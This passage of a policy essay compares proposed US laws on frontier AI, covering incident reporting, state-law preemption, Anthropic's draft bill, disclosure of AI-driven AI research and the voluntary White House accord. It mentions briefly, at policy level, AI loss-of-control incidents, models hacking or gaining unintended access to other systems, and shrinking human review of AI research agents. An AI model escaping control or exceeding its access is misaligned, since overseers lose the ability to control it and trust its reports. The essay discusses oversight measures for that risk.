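Much of this resembles the state laws, but the bill defines an incident more broadly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody got hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. It adds that the sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in their June draft to 72 hours. OpenAI would presumably have had to report the Hugging Face attack by July 23, although the bill does not define "loss of control."

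Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official could require additional information in incident reports, but only by regulation, after public notice and comment. The under secretary could act faster with very large developers, by ordering a new assessment at any time for certain purposes, such as monitoring a significant change in risk, or by asking to see the materials behind any assessment. An official who read that a model "rarely" helped with a pathogen could then find out how many attempts that took, if the assessor had kept the figure. The bill gives officials no comparable way to question smaller developers.

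The bill omits two things that would have mattered to BIS. It does not require notice of planned training runs, so officials might first hear of a model in a summary of internal risks. It also lets the under secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and the first order could last at most 45 days. No federal official could restrict a model on this ground in any other way. That limit might have ruled out the letter to Anthropic, though Commerce could have argued that the letter concerned foreign access rather than an imminent catastrophe.

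### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill turns a policy framework that the company published in June into legal text. That framework covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A laboratory with no revenue would therefore be covered if it spent enough on research, whereas the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act and the California law would not cover it.

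Developers would test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major safety incidents to Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a listed kind. The draft is private, and Baker Botts' summary doesn't mention a deadline for the developers' own reports or any power for Commerce to add questions.

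Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects to the high threshold and to the possibility that developers would pay their own evaluators.

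Charlie Bullock, who had defended the BIS proposal in 2024, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The high threshold is for blocking a model, and companies would presumably have to report much smaller incidents. But a developer might be more willing to report a bad test result if a judge had to agree before anyone could act on it.

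| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Developers that Commerce designates | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger ones | The largest developers |
| What officials receive | Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | Incidents, internal-use risks, audits and assessments | Major incidents; imminent risks found by evaluators |
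| Deadline | 7 days | 72 hours for incidents; usually quarterly for internal-use risks | 72 hours for evaluators |
| Officials' own questions | Yes, within reports and to check compliance | By regulation; faster for very large developers | None described |
| State AI laws | No general override | Overrides three kinds of state law | Overrides some |

Members of Congress have also proposed more specialized bills. The AI Systems Transparency Act, from two senators from each party, would require public disclosures on matters such as data collection and safeguards, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, want developers to keep the ability to shut down their most advanced systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan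 AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce laws that do not target AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this ban. A state could argue that a law already in force imposes no new obligations, but the sponsors' summary would make that argument harder.

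The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* reports that Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, defends the bill as a uniform standard instead of a "fifty-state patchwork." The patchwork is limited so far, though other states could add their own laws.

The override would also remove state powers that the bill does not replace. New York's regulator would probably lose its power to write rules requiring more information about catastrophic risks. The clause would probably also stop states from requiring notice of large training runs for safety reasons, because it covers disclosures about "training" that relate to those risks. Neither the states nor the federal government would then require such notice. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections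 of its own.

The timing creates another gap. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the states would apparently have to stop enforcing their laws at once. Commerce would have until August 28, 2027 to set up a way to receive incident reports, and large developers would not need a framework or their first audit until March 2028. Congress could close this gap by delaying the override of state laws until the federal duties begin.

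*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law by Americans for Responsible Innovation, would instead treat a company that complies with a federal rule as also satisfying a state rule on the same conduct, but only if the federal rule is at least as protective. States could still set stricter rules. This would spare companies much of the duplicate paperwork, though they might still face several different sets of stricter state rules.

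Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law." Its October draft would override some state laws, which is consistent with that position only if the draft would itself be a strong federal law. Bullock's comparison with the FRONTIER Act gives some reason to doubt that it would.

### How developers use AI to build AI

In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The group's August blueprint had already set out a system for such disclosures.

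The blueprint gives three reasons. If AI systems do much of the research, dangerous abilities of every kind could arrive faster than officials can revise their standards. People may also review less of the work as its volume grows. Finally, experts disagree about whether AI systems that improve AI will produce runaway progress or stall, and the companies hold the evidence. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement," meaning that AI was already speeding up its own development.

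The proposed law would apply to developers that have started training a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in the share of its research done by AI. These requirements are modeled on US securities law, under which public companies file quarterly reports and announce major events between them.

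Filings would be based on figures that an inspector can check against records, such as the share of computing that AI systems use for autonomous research. They would also give the share of the systems' output that people examine. If AI agents at one company made 40,000 changes to its research code in a quarter and staff reviewed 2,000 of them, the share reviewed would be 5%. If the agents made 200,000 changes the next quarter and staff still reviewed 2,000, the share would fall to 1%, even though the company had not relaxed any policy. A report that counted only the staff assigned to oversight would not show this drop.

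These measures have weaknesses. If a researcher approves a hundred experiments with one click, a company might or might not call them autonomous. An agent could find an important new training method using very little computing power. Americans for Responsible Innovation would therefore ask whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge each action and can step in before the company uses the result. Companies could estimate how many hours of researchers' work the AI replaced, but only as a supplement, because such estimates are hard to audit.

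A fixed form written in 2024 would probably not have covered any of this. The 2023 executive order did not include AI research among its subjects for testing, though BIS's open-ended fourth topic, "other information" about safety, reliability or national security, might have covered it. The question also suits an industrial survey unusually well, because BIS already asked industries about employment, production and research spending, and this question concerns who or what does an industry's research.

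The AI Incident Reporting Act would name the subject but might require few reports on it, because a developer would report only if a model showed the ability "when unprompted," and research agents normally work on tasks that staff have given them. A single report that a model has crossed a threshold also provides less information than a series of quarterly reports. The blueprint would put broad categories in the statute and let officials revise the measures by rule. This would give them some flexibility, but less than BIS would have had, since it could have changed its questions each quarter.

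### The case for staying voluntary

The Trump administration has preferred pledges to legislation. On September 29, 2026, the president and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and use, and keep them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
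- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

President Trump called this "self-policing." The accord allows that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

The Trump administration's argument is partly economic. It described Biden's reporting requirement as overly burdensome, and it has relied on pledges and executive orders to sustain an AI boom that industry leaders credit with driving the economy. Trump has also denied that the danger justifies a burden, calling the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax." That denial is hard to reconcile with the actions of his own officials, who have taken models offline and delayed releases because of security risks.

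A better argument for a voluntary pledge is that it can take effect sooner than a law. The companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in March 2027, developers could wait until March 2028 for their first audit. Companies can also revise a badly written pledge, while a poor legal definition may last for years.

But the accord does little to inform the government. Its auditors report to the companies' boards, and none of its four layers requires a company to tell officials about an incident. Crowell & Moring notes that many developers already have internal safety teams, so part of what the companies promised was in place during the summer's breaches.

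Voluntary arrangements can be burdensome too. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, called the administration's unpublished testing framework "de facto licensing". He expected it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

### Who would gain from mandatory rules

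Reuters reported that on September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. OpenAI's June paper had already proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the recent state laws into federal law and then override the states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI also wanted CAISI to become the government's main evaluator of frontier models and to measure recursive self-improvement.

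A company that asks for regulation may expect to benefit from it. Compliance costs take up a smaller share of a large developer's budget. If audits, lawyers and record-keeping cost $5 million a year, a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI development would pay 0.05% of its budget. A company that spends about $333 million a year, just enough to reach the FRONTIER Act's second tier, would pay 1.5%. That disadvantage is hardly enough to keep a company out of the market, and the smaller company is exempt from the bill's most expensive requirement, the licensed assessments.

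The largest developers may gain more from the override, which would replace several sets of state rules with one that they helped to shape. That is a good reason to read their drafts skeptically, but not a reason to prefer the accord, whose six signatories plan to "meet regularly to establish standards." The incumbents would therefore write the rules there as well. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Smaller companies would have a better chance to object if an agency set the standards after public comment.

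### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. From January, they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote.

According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July. It referred the AI Incident Reporting Act to one. Congress had passed neither bill by late November. Both will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Republicans still hoped in November to pass an AI bill before that date.

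Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only less strict state laws and would require more incident reporting. It would also add disclosures and audits on the use of AI to build AI, bringing it much closer to the ideas of Americans for Responsible Innovation.

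More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three leaders. It plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. Democratic leaders have not agreed on who will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work from their committees.

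A Democratic majority cannot pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to support the bill. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. If every member voted, that would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which would require up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Moran's bill shows that some Republicans want mandatory reporting, and the accord allows for later legislation. Meanwhile, the new majority can question AI companies at hearings and issue subpoenas, which don't need the president's signature.
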